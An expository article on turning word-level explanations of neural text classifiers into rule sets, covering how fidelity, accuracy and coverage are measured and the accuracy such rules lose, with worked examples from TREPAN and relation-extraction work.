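# Turning word-level explanations into rules that summarise a neural model, and the accuracy this costs

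## From marked words to a set of rules

Rule extraction rewrites the behaviour of a trained neural network as if-then statements that a person can read. For networks that classify text, these rules are mostly about words, such as "if a review contains 'dull' and does not contain 'never', output 'negative'". One way to obtain them starts from explanations of single predictions. A program marks the words that mattered in each of thousands of predictions, and a second program condenses the marks into one rule set. The rules are far easier to read than the network, but they only approximate it and usually get more answers wrong than it does.

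A neural text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a review, or harmful or harmless for a message to a chatbot. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Layers of arithmetic then mix the embeddings, so that "great" contributes something different after "not" than it does alone. A last layer scores every label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave the usual reasons why people cannot read such a network directly. It has too many numbers, the effect of one input depends on the others, and a concept meaningful to a person is often spread across many internal units. The network that the rules should imitate is called the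 source model.

A local explanation accounts for one prediction. If the source model labels "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" as negative, the explanation might give "rude" a score of 0.45, "cold" 0.30 and every other word close to zero. A global explanation describes how the model behaves on any input. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) sorted 50 papers on explaining language models and classed 46 as local and 4 as global. The survey looked for work that justifies predictions, which favours local explanations. Still, anyone who wants a global account of a text model has many more local tools to build from than global ones.

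### Where the word scores come from

The scores that take the least computation come from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which a label's score changes when the numbers in a word's embedding change slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, replaced the label's score $S_c$ with a straight-line approximation around the actual input and used the size of the slope, $|\partial S_c/\partial e|$, as the measure of importance. This gives one number per embedding dimension, so the numbers must be pooled to score a whole word. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to do this: add up the squares, add up the raw gradients, or multiply each gradient by the embedding value before adding (gradient times input). Scores based on the straight-line approximation can be misleading. On "I hate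 the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network had high scores only on the second clause, yet it classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues ran the second clause alone, the network confidently classified it as positive, so the low-scoring words had decided the outcome for the full sentence.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the network's internals. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the source model on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the outputs. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The explanation is the linear model's word weights, and a cap limits how many can be non-zero. In one example, a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME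 showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Imagine revealing the words of a text to the model one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output moves when a given word arrives. The word's score is that movement averaged over all possible orders:

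$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of words in the text, $f(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the words in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. A 20-word text already has about a million subsets, so practical versions use only a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee also proved that one particular weighting of the damaged copies, unlike LIME's own, makes a LIME-style regression return these same values.

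With rationales, by contrast, selecting words is part of the prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) jointly trains two networks, a generator that picks a subset of the words and an encoder that predicts from that subset alone. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for each selected word and another for each break between selected and unselected words, which pushes the generator towards short phrases. The generator learns without labels showing which words to pick. On beer reviews, 96% of the words it picked for a beer's appearance fell in sentences that annotators had tagged as being about appearance, against 81% for a selector based on attention weights. The method gives each word a yes-or-no mark instead of a score. It explains only the model trained this way, whereas gradients, LIME and SHAP can explain an existing classifier.

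These techniques often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. The techniques disagree partly because there are several ways to treat a word as absent. One can delete it, blank it, or replace it with something typical, and each choice gives different scores. Token scores can also shift when someone paraphrases the text, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) notes. Any rule set built from the marks depends on how its builder treated absent words, and is open to the same doubts about faithfulness, meaning whether the marks reflect what drove the model.

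### Why a pile of explanations is not yet a global one

Even perfectly faithful scores for a text leave out how its words combine, which a rule needs to state. Suppose one model outputs 1 only if two words are both present, a second outputs 1 if either is present, and a third outputs half a point for each. On a text containing both words, all three output 1, and if absence means deletion, SHAP gives each word exactly one half in every case. If one word is removed, however, the models output 0, 1 and one half respectively. Someone writing a rule has to know which model they are describing, and they cannot tell from the scores for that one text. In the second model, adding one of the words also changes nothing if the other is already present.

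A word's weight in one explanation may also not apply to new text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, showed LIME explanations for two sentences, one containing "not bad" and the other "not good". "Not" has a positive weight in the "not bad" sentence, but a reader who applied that weight to "not good" would get the model's behaviour backwards. Because the explanation doesn't show where the weight stops applying, they proposed explaining each prediction with a rule that states its condition, such as "not" and "bad" both being present.

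Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, measured how unreliable this sort of generalising can be. They took a sentiment classifier and a sentence in which "memorable" had the highest SHAP score, 0.48. The natural generalisation, that words at least as positive as "memorable" have scores at least as high, applied to 1.6% of the words in a test set and was correct for 3.1% of those. To make the rule correct 90% of the time, they had to widen the predicted range to between −0.01 and 1, which is close to no prediction at all. Another natural rule, that stop words such as "for" have negligible scores (between −0.05 and 0.05), held for 64% of them. These rules predict explanation scores, not labels, so they cannot replace the classifier, but they are a fair test of generalising from one example, which failed here.

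Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2016 that an explanation can be accurate near one input and wrong elsewhere. To explain a model as a whole, they chose a few representative explanations and left a person to read them and generalise. A global surrogate, by contrast, is a simpler model, here a rule set, that labels new texts itself, so its errors can be counted. The basic measures are fidelity, the share of texts on which the surrogate gives the source model's output, and coverage, the share on which any rule applies.

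### The forms a rule can take

The simplest rule tests for a single word, such as "if the text contains 'refund', output 'complaint'". A conjunction joins several tests, some of which may require a word to be absent. Craven uses a small network to show why absences matter. It has five on-off inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it outputs "yes" when the weights of the active inputs sum to more than 9. Inputs 1 and 2 together reach 10, but turning on input 5 lowers the total to 6. The rule "1 and 2" is therefore sometimes false, and the correct rule is "1 and 2 and not 5". An m-of-n rule, which holds when at least m of n listed conditions hold, can replace a long string of conjunctions.

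A rule set also needs a policy for texts that match several rules. In an ordered decision list, the first matching rule determines the class, and a default class covers texts that match none. Ordering keeps each rule short, but the tenth rule applies only when the first nine do not match, so readers cannot understand it alone. Readers can understand each rule in an unordered set alone, but two rules may give opposite answers for the same text, so the builder needs a vote or some other tie-break.

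Rules can test word order and grammar as well as the presence of words. A skipgram is an ordered sequence of words that allows gaps, so "not … good" matches "not very good". A syntactic pattern tests grammar, for instance whether a company name is the object of the verb "founded" and a person's name is its subject. Such patterns can separate sentences that contain the same words in different roles, though they depend on a parser analysing the grammar correctly.

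### Five reviews, three rules

In an invented example, a source model has labelled five restaurant reviews, and an explanation method has marked the words behind each label.

| Review | Source model's output | Marked words |
|---|---|---|
| The food was great. | positive | great |
| Great music, friendly staff. | positive | great, friendly |
| The soup was not great. | negative | not, great |
| Our waiter was rude. | negative | rude |
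| Rude staff, cold soup. | negative | rude, cold |

Start with the word that has the most marks. "Great" has three, two in positive reviews and one in a negative review, so a plain word test would get the soup wrong. The other marked word in that review, "not", separates it from the rest. "Rude" has marks in two reviews, both negative. At this point every review matches some rule, and "friendly" and "cold" have nothing left to add. As an ordered list:

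1. If "not" and "great" are both present, output negative.
2. If "great" is present, output positive.
3. If "rude" is present, output negative.

The default class is negative, the most common output among the five. If the set were unordered, the second rule would have to require "great" to be present and "not" to be absent.

A new review, "The wine was not that great", matches the top rule, which outputs negative, as does the source model. Another, "Delicious bread, we will be back", matches no rule, so the list defaults to negative, while the source model, which learned "delicious" in training, outputs positive. More reviews and more rules would probably fix that error. Greater coverage would not help with a sentence like "Not only great food but a great view", which matches a rule that gives the wrong output.

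The rules copy the source model's outputs, not the diners' true opinions. If the model had mislabelled the soup review, a good copy would mislabel it too.

### Earlier work: querying the network

Rule extraction is older than word-level explanation. Craven counts a 1988 method by Saito and Nakano among the first. It searched through conjunctions of on-off inputs and tested each candidate by switching the inputs and watching the network's answer. With n such inputs there are $3^n$ possible conjunctions, because each input can be required, forbidden or ignored. Twenty inputs give about 3.5 billion, so the search needed strict limits on rule length. (In this literature a "local" method was one that extracted rules for each internal unit separately. The present sense, one explanation per prediction, came later.)

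Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, turned the search for rules into a learning problem. Because the network can label any invented example, a rule learner can always get more data. Their best-known system, TREPAN, uses this approach to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from top to bottom amounts to one rule. At each step, TREPAN expands the branch that could most increase the tree's agreement with the network, generating new examples that satisfy all the tests leading to that branch. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* tested TREPAN on four data sets, with trees capped at 15 internal nodes, and compared it with C4.5, a standard tree learner trained directly on the data.

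| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 2.7 | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 3.0 | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 2.7 | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 1.4 | 95.9% | 89.2% |

The extracted trees were at most three points less accurate than the networks, which is a small gap. They were also more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned from the data alone, although on the promoter data that difference was not statistically significant.

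These data sets, however, had between 13 and 64 input features, while a text classifier has a vocabulary of thousands of words. Random combinations of words are rarely sentences, so a model's answers to invented queries are a poor guide to how it treats real text. This is probably a large part of why later work on text took a different approach. After LIME and rationales appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, researchers could use them to narrow thousands of candidate words to the handful that mattered in each prediction, and build rules from those. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020), for example, starts from gradient scores.

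### Understanding the model or replacing it

People extract rules for two purposes, which favour different rules. The first is to understand the source model, whether to check it before trusting it, find out what it learned from its training data, or see where it goes wrong. The second is to run the rules in place of the model. Craven lists practical advantages of the second use, including being able to edit one rule without changing the rest, or translate the rules into a database query.

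If the rules are meant to help people understand the model, fidelity matters most, including fidelity to the model's mistakes. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin were sceptical of this use because a simple imitation cannot capture everything a complex model does, and readers who cannot tell where it fails may confidently draw wrong conclusions. This is a serious objection to any rule set published without its error rates, but a weaker one when measured fidelity and coverage are reported. If the rules are meant to replace the model, the accuracy gap matters more, and disagreement with the model can even be welcome. For example, someone auditing the classifier that relied on "Posting" would want "if 'Posting' is present, output atheism" at the top of the list, while someone planning to use the rules on new posts would want to delete that line.

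## How a rule set is scored against the model it copies

Someone auditing a model and someone replacing it both start from the same comparison. Each test input $x$ has a source model output $M(x)$, a rule set output $R(x)$ and a correct label $y(x)$. With $N$ test inputs that played no part in building the rules, the two main scores are

$$\text{fidelity } F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}[R(x)=M(x)],\qquad \text{accuracy } A_R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}[R(x)=y(x)]$$

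Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not, so each score is a share of the inputs. Replacing $R$ with $M$ in the second formula gives the source model's accuracy, $a$. The accuracy gap is $a-A_R$. Fidelity doesn't require correct labels, so anyone who can run the model can measure it on as much unlabelled text as they can collect.

Coverage in the same notation is

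$$c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}[\text{some rule matches }x]$$

The usual measures of readability are the number of rules, $K$, and their average length, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ell_k$, where $\ell_k$ is the number of conditions in rule $k$. The three restaurant rules, for example, have lengths 2, 1 and 1, so their average length is 1.33. For an ordered list, this average understates how much the reader has to follow, because each rule depends on the ones before it.

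### What happens to unmatched inputs

An input that matches no rule still gets an output, the default class. If $f$ is the fidelity on covered inputs and $d$ is the fidelity of the default class on the rest, then

$$F=c\,f+(1-c)\,d$$

Suppose the rules cover 60% of inputs and agree with the model on 95% of those, while the default class agrees with it on 55% of the rest. Overall fidelity is then 79% (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.55). Scoring only the covered inputs would give 95% for the same rules, and counting every uncovered input as a failure would give 57%. A fidelity figure is hard to interpret unless its author states how uncovered inputs were scored.

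A rule set's score can depend heavily on how the measure treats inputs that no rule covers. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (2021) compared five rule extractors on 15 data sets. On the Bank data set, the rules from an extractor called REFNE covered 1.02% of the inputs and scored 1.02% for correctness. The two figures match, apparently because the rules were right on nearly every input they covered and the measure counted all other inputs as wrong. The rules from another extractor, TREPAN, covered all of the Bank inputs and got 92.73% right.

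The formula also gives the change in fidelity from adding a rule. Suppose a new rule takes over a share $\Delta c$ of all inputs from the default class. If the rule agrees with the model on a share $g$ of those inputs, and the default agreed on a share $d'$, overall fidelity changes by $\Delta c\,(g-d')$. A rule that takes over 10% of the inputs with $g=0.85$ and $d'=0.55$ adds 3 percentage points. If $g$ is lower than $d'$, the rule raises coverage but lowers fidelity. This can easily happen when one class is so common that the default already matches the model 90% of the time.

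### From fidelity to accuracy

Where the rules and the model give the same output, both are right or both are wrong, so these inputs contribute nothing to the accuracy gap. Only disagreements can, and they make up $1-F$ of the inputs. Therefore

$$|a-A_R|\le 1-F$$

If the rules have fidelity $F$, their accuracy can be at most $1-F$ lower or higher than the model's. *Explainable AI* (2022), a review of applications to brain imaging, notes that an explainer with high fidelity to an accurate model is also accurate. If a model is 95% accurate and the rules have 95% fidelity, the rules must be at least 90% accurate.

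With two classes there is an exact formula, because whenever the rules and the model disagree, one of them is right. Let $f_c$ be fidelity on the inputs that the model gets right and $f_w$ fidelity on those it gets wrong. Then

$$A_R=a\,f_c+(1-a)(1-f_w)$$

The first term counts the model's right answers that the rules reproduce, and the second counts the model's mistakes that they don't. With two classes, the rules are right whenever they differ from a mistaken model. With more classes, they may replace one wrong label with another, so the formula gives only an upper limit on their accuracy. If fidelity is perfect, $f_c$ and $f_w$ are both 1, and the rules have the model's accuracy, $a$, because they also reproduce its mistakes.

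In an invented example, a model sorts 1,000 messages into harmful and harmless and gets 900 right. Three rule sets each give the same label as the model on 915 of the messages.

| Rule set | Agreements on the 900 it gets right | Agreements on the 100 it gets wrong | Fidelity | Rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 855 | 60 | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| B | 815 | 100 | 91.5% | 81.5% |
| C | 900 | 15 | 91.5% | 98.5% |

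Set A has $f_c=0.95$ and $f_w=0.6$, so it loses 45 of the model's right answers, corrects 40 of its mistakes and ends up half a point less accurate than the model. Set B copies every mistake and is 8.5 points less accurate, the largest drop its fidelity allows. Set C is 8.5 points more accurate. A gain that large would be surprising for rules trained only on the model's outputs, without the correct labels, but smaller gains do occur. A short list of rules can't reproduce every exception in a network's behaviour, and some of those exceptions are errors.

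One can also run the calculation backwards on published results. With two classes, the share of inputs on which the model is right and the rules are wrong equals $(1-F+a-A_R)/2$. TREPAN's tree for the DNA promoter data agreed with the network on 85.7% of cases and was 3.0 points less accurate, so the network alone was right on 8.65% of cases and the tree alone on 5.65%. The two gave different answers about one time in seven, despite the small gap in accuracy.

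### Zhou's dilemma

In *Rule Extraction*, Zhi-Hua Zhou (2004) argued that researchers should not pursue fidelity and accuracy together. At the time, most researchers judged extracted rules by FACC, a 1995 framework that covers fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether rules from different training sessions classify test inputs alike) and comprehensibility (the number of rules and of conditions per rule). Zhou and two colleagues had built an extractor that gave either high fidelity with moderate accuracy or the reverse, depending on its settings, and it was not obvious which to prefer.

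Fidelity and accuracy conflict on inputs that the network gets wrong, because a rule cannot both copy the network's answer and give the correct one. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and proposed that researchers drop fidelity from the framework if the rules are to replace the network, and drop accuracy if the rules are to explain it. Rules meant to explain the network should not be more accurate than it is, since they would then fail to show how it works. Zhou regarded replacement as the main goal.

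Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agreed that there is no coherent halfway point, and complained that researchers often train for one measure and then evaluate with another. Some of the evidence comes from decision trees that imitated car-driving programs. Medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest ones, although the largest matched the original program on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases. The same can't happen with a text classifier, because a copy that matches it on 99.9% of messages can differ from it in accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A driving program's actions change the situations it faces next, so small disagreements can build up, whereas classifying one message doesn't affect the next.

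Bewley also points out that fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it, and this does apply here. Rules might copy a harm classifier very well on ordinary chat but badly on the borderline messages that an auditor cares about.

Zhou's argument seems right about what to optimise, but it is a less convincing reason to leave one score out of a paper. The three rule sets in the table above have the same fidelity, so a reader who saw only that score could not tell B from C. Publishing both scores, along with the model's accuracy, takes almost no extra effort and lets readers calculate how many of the disagreements are the rules' mistakes and how many are the model's.

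The dilemma also matters less when the source model is accurate, because copying the model and answering correctly conflict only on inputs that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and a rule set has 80% fidelity. The rules disagree with the model on 20% of inputs, but the model is wrong on only 5%. On at least 15% of inputs, then, the rules disagree with a correct model and so give a wrong answer.

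### When one class dominates

If a classifier flags 5% of messages as harmful, a list with no rules and a default class of "harmless" has 95% fidelity. This is the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common class. It equals the share of the model's most common output when measuring fidelity, and the share of the most common correct label when measuring accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify the rows of tables. Across their 49 data sets, the most common class made up between about a tenth and 93% of the rows. They point out that 85% agreement is far less informative when one class makes up 93% of the rows than when there are ten evenly balanced classes.

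F1 can also measure agreement with the model if one treats the model's outputs as the truth. Take "harmful" as the positive class. Let $TP$ be the number of messages that both the rules and the model flag, $FP$ the number that only the rules flag, and $FN$ the number that only the model flags. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The empty list has an F1 of zero. Suppose a second rule set flags 5% of messages, the same share as the model, and the model flags half of those messages too. Its fidelity is again 95%, but its F1 is 50%.

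The limit on the accuracy gap does not apply to F1. If the classifier in this example made no mistakes, the empty list would have an accuracy gap of 5 points and an F1 gap of 100 points. So when a study reports only F1, high fidelity does not guarantee that the loss is small.

Cohen's kappa takes a different approach and subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{F-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_k P(M=k)\,P(R=k)$$

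The term $p_e$ is how often the rules and the model would agree if the rules assigned each label $k$ at their usual rate but regardless of the text. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the rule set that flags 5% of messages, $p_e=0.05^2+0.95^2=0.905$, so kappa is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47. For the empty list, $p_e$ is 0.95 and kappa is 0. Unlike F1, kappa works for any number of classes and doesn't require choosing a positive one.

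### Nine data sets

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, measured several of these scores side by side. Seven of their data sets recorded behaviour, such as Facebook likes or supermarket purchases, and two contained text. The main source models were logistic regressions, which add up one weight per feature, so the results bear on neural networks only indirectly. Rule builders face much the same difficulty with neural networks, though, because there are thousands of words and each appears in few texts.

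The researchers trained a decision tree to predict the model's outputs instead of the correct labels. They limited the tree to five levels of tests, so it could produce at most 32 rules with up to five conditions each. One version of the tree tested single features, such as words. Another tested "metafeatures", which are groups of related features that an algorithm finds in the data. Each test in that version checked what share of a text's words belonged to a group.

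They also measured stability by drawing ten random resamples of the training data, extracting rules from each, and comparing the features used by every pair of rule sets. For feature sets $F_v$ and $F_w$, the overlap is $|F_v\cap F_w|/|F_v\cup F_w|$, which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. This measure is stricter than the consistency in FACC, since two rule sets can classify every text alike while using different words. The table shows both text data sets and two of the others, with the share of the most common label in brackets.

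| Data set | Conditions on | Fidelity | F1 fidelity | Stability | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tweets (83.9%) | words | 90.5% | 64.0% | 33.1% | 1.85 |
| | word groups | 90.8% | 65.5% | 17.7% | 1.25 |
| Newsgroup posts (95.8%) | words | 96.4% | 32.7% | 26.5% | 0.47 |
| | word groups | 96.1% | 27.7% | 15.8% | 0.84 |
| Facebook likes (67.6%) | pages | 75.1% | 41.4% | 11.7% | 10.39 |
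| | page groups | 81.7% | 68.0% | 18.8% | 5.57 |
| Flickr photos (63.1%) | single features | 63.2% | 0.8% | 38.4% | 19.08 |
| | feature groups | 83.7% | 78.1% | 38.7% | 2.54 |

The Flickr model predicted whether a photo would attract many comments. Rules over single features matched its predictions 63.2% of the time, but their F1 of 0.8% shows that they almost never predicted many comments. These two averages imply a kappa below 0.01.

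The newsgroup result is easier to misread. The task was to pick out posts about atheism. The word rules had 96.4% fidelity, and replacing the model with them lowered accuracy by only 0.47 points, but answering "not atheism" every time would have lowered it by only 0.83. Kappa, by the same rough calculation, was about 0.3. On the airline tweets, where the task was to detect positive sentiment, the model beat the majority baseline by 5.4 points, and the word rules kept about two thirds of that advantage.

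F1 scores also need a baseline. In a small film-viewing data set, 71% of users belonged to the positive class, so labelling every user positive would give an F1 of about 83%. The rules over single films scored 82.0%, slightly below that baseline.

Ramon and colleagues concluded that grouping features helps. Fidelity rose on eight of the nine data sets, by 6.05 points on average over all nine, and nearly all of that average gain came from the behavioural data. Accuracy rose on seven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The case for grouping is weak for text, where it changed fidelity by about a quarter of a point on each of the two data sets, up on one and down on the other, and cut stability by 40% or more.

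They also found a trade-off between fidelity and stability. Deeper trees generally copied the model better, but their features varied more from one resample to the next. As the number of groups increased, fidelity rose and then fell, while stability mostly declined. Anyone who plans to publish a rule set as the definitive account of a model should probably worry about this, since a slightly different training sample could have produced rules about other words.

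On data from a Czech dating site, rules over single features predicted users' gender with 94.4% accuracy, against 82.7% for the model they copied. Ramon and colleagues concluded that the complex model was unnecessary there. A third version of the rules, which used a different grouping algorithm, reportedly reached 99.6% accuracy with 93.1% fidelity. These figures can't all be correct and come from the same test data, because rules that agree with the model on 93.1% of inputs can be at most 6.9 points more accurate than it, or 89.6%. The same reasoning can be used to check any published table of this kind.

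### A stricter test

Even with kappa alongside it, fidelity compares only outputs. Biloš and colleagues set a higher bar. The networks they studied read a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new row without further training, and the researchers looked for a simple rule that describes each network's last steps. For a network called TabPFNv2 the rule is a vote. Each labelled row votes for its own label, with a weight equal to the attention it receives in one late layer, attention being the network's internal weighting of which rows to draw on. For another, TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's internal representations of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. These are not rules about words, but the test would suit any surrogate. It has four conditions:

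1. The surrogate's predicted probabilities have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's. This checks whether the surrogate is confident on the same inputs, as well as whether it picks the same label.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 points of the model's.
3. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels is at least 0.8.
4. The surrogate still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network that the rule names.

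The second condition is weak without the third. On a two-class task, two classifiers that are each 80% accurate disagree on 40% of inputs if they never get the same input wrong.

The vote met the first two conditions on 40 of the 49 data sets, and the nearest-average rule met them on 43. These counts leave out kappa and the intervention. Over all 49 data sets, the vote averaged 80.4% accuracy against the network's 85.4%, a gap of 5 points. It stays within the 3-point limit only on data with fewer classes. The limits are conventional, and moderate changes to them shift the counts by a few data sets.

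The fourth condition matters because, judged by fidelity alone, the best available account of TabPFNv2 would be TabICLv2, a network that appears to work quite differently. The two networks gave the same label 93.4% of the time, whereas TabPFNv2 and its own vote agreed only 87.4% of the time.

To test the vote, Biloš and colleagues replaced the attention weights in the relevant layer with equal ones. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 48.8%, about the majority baseline. This is good evidence that the network needs those weights. It does not quite meet the fourth condition, because the experiment removes the part that the rule names instead of keeping only that part. The researchers accept that the test shows only that the weights are necessary, and that other components may contribute when there are many classes.

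For rules over words, the equivalent experiment would edit the text. To test the rule "if the text contains 'refund', output 'complaint'", one can delete "refund" and see whether the model's answer changes, or blank out everything else and see whether the answer stays the same. If customers who write "refund" nearly always write "unacceptable" as well, the rule could have high fidelity while the model responds only to "unacceptable", and scores computed on unedited messages would not reveal this.

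## Relation extraction: from explanation words to syntactic patterns

If a network could use only the words it marks, nobody would need to check a word rule by editing texts. Tang and Surdeanu (2022), in *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire*, tried to build such a network. They trained one part to mark the important words in a sentence and another to predict from those words, then converted the marked words into syntactic rules. On one data set, their best rule set scored about 2 F1 points below the network, but some of its rules came from the test sentences. Without those rules, the gap was at least 12 points on that data set and almost 29 on another.

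### The task

Relation extraction means identifying how two named things in a sentence are connected. The input is a sentence, two names in it (the subject and the object) and the type of each name, such as person, organisation or city. The output is one relation from a fixed list, or "no relation". For "John was born in London", with John as the subject and London as the object, the correct output is "city of birth".

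Rules that only test for the presence of words do badly at relation extraction. "Anna, who was born in Lyon, met Boris in Oslo" contains "born", two people and two cities, but of the four person-city pairs, only Anna and Lyon have the "born in" relation. A rule has to specify how "born" connects to each name, and a dependency tree is a convenient way to do this. A parser builds the tree by linking each word to the word it depends on and labelling the link. In "John was born in London", "John" depends on "born" as its subject, and "London" depends on "born" through the preposition "in".

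Tang and Surdeanu used two data sets. TACRED covers facts about people and organisations, such as someone's children or a company's parent company, and has one labelled pair of names per sentence. CoNLL04 has five relations, including where a person lives and where an organisation is based, and its sentences often contain several at once. Systems are scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's output relations that are correct) and recall (the share of the true relations that it finds). A correct "no relation" counts towards neither.

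### Training the marks and the predictions together

The network starts with SpanBERT, a language model that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the whole sentence. Placeholders for the types replace the two names, so SpanBERT receives something like "PERSON was born in CITY" and cannot memorise facts about particular people. Three classifiers use the vectors:

- The no-relation classifier decides whether the sentence expresses any listed relation. It uses the vector of a special token at the start of the sentence, which summarises the whole text.
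- The explanation classifier marks each word as important or unimportant.
- The relation classifier chooses the relation. It averages the vectors of the marked words, does the same for the subject and for the object, and joins the three averages end to end:

$$h=\bar h_{\text{marked}}\circ\bar h_{\text{subject}}\circ\bar h_{\text{object}}$$

To train the explanation classifier, Tang and Surdeanu needed sentences with the important words marked. They took these words from hand-written rules instead of paying people to mark them. If a rule gives the correct relation for a training sentence, the words in the rule count as important and all others as unimportant. For TACRED, they combined existing word patterns with 38 syntactic rules that one of them wrote, an average of 7.27 rules per relation. For CoNLL04, they used 19 rules, an average of 3.8 per relation. These seed rules matched only 20.7%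 of the TACRED training sentences that contain a relation, and 24.2% of those in CoNLL04.

Training begins with only the matched sentences. After this "burn-in" period, the network must identify the important words in the other sentences itself. Suppose the explanation classifier gives "born" a score of 0.86, "in" 0.25 and "was" 0.19. Words above 0.8 count as important and words below 0.2 as unimportant, so only "in" is undecided, which leaves two candidates, "born" and "born in". The relation classifier scores the correct relation using each candidate, and the candidate that gives the higher score becomes the training target for the explanation classifier. Sentences had 85 candidates on average in the first pass after burn-in, and 22 after ten passes.

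The network reached an F1 of 70.52 on TACRED and 79.46 on CoNLL04, compared with 70.07 and 75.78 for a standard SpanBERT classifier, which marks no words. Only the CoNLL04 difference was statistically significant, but marking words did not make the predictions worse. The number of seed rules also had little effect on the predictions. With at most one rule per relation, F1 on TACRED was still 69.21, although the marks then matched the words in the hand-written rules less closely.

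### From "daughter" to a rule

Tang and Surdeanu illustrate the rule generator with the sentence "John's daughter, Emma, likes swimming." John is the subject and Emma the object, and both are people.

1. The relation classifier outputs "children", meaning that the object is a child of the subject.
2. The explanation classifier marks one word, "daughter". This becomes the trigger, a word that must be present for the rule to match.
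3. The generator finds the shortest path in the dependency tree from the trigger to each name. "John" depends on "daughter" as its possessor, a link labelled `nmod:poss`. "Emma" is in apposition to "daughter", meaning that it renames the same person, and that link has the label `appos`.
4. The generator enters the relation, the trigger, the two types and the two paths into a blank template. The template is in Odin, a language for writing patterns over dependency trees.

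In simplified form, the finished rule is:

```
relation:  children
trigger:   daughter
subject:   a person, linked to the trigger by nmod:poss
object:    a person, linked to the trigger by appos
```

Neither path passes through "likes swimming", so the rule ignores those words. It would also match "Maria's youngest daughter, Lucia, lives in Rome", because "youngest" is on neither path. It would not match "Maria's son, Luca", which lacks the trigger, or "Lucia is the daughter of Maria", which has the trigger but different paths. Matching is exact, so a sentence must satisfy every condition.

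The generator repeats these steps for every sentence that no manual rule matches, and adds each new rule to the set. It never merges similar rules or discards bad ones.

### The scores

Tang and Surdeanu tested three groups of rules, separately and in combination. The manual rules are the seed rules. The training rules come from the training sentences and combine the correct relation labels with the words that the network marked. The test rules come from the test sentences and use the network's predicted labels, with no human annotation.

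| System | TACRED F1 | Gap to network | CoNLL04 F1 | Gap to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 70.52 | – | 79.46 | – |
| Manual rules | 37.81 | 32.71 | 28.24 | 51.22 |
| Training rules | 37.52 | 33.00 | 39.07 | 40.39 |
| Test rules | 57.27 | 13.25 | 57.77 | 21.69 |
| Manual + training | 58.20 | 12.32 | 50.84 | 28.62 |
| Manual + test | 68.31 | 2.21 | 63.80 | 15.66 |
| Training + test | 47.40 | 23.12 | 59.29 | 20.17 |
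| All three | 63.85 | 6.67 | 64.80 | 14.66 |

In the journal version of the paper, Tang and Surdeanu (2023) wrote that all three groups of rules together come within 3 points of the network on TACRED, but in their table that combination is 6.67 points behind. The manual and test rules without the training rules are 2.21 points behind.

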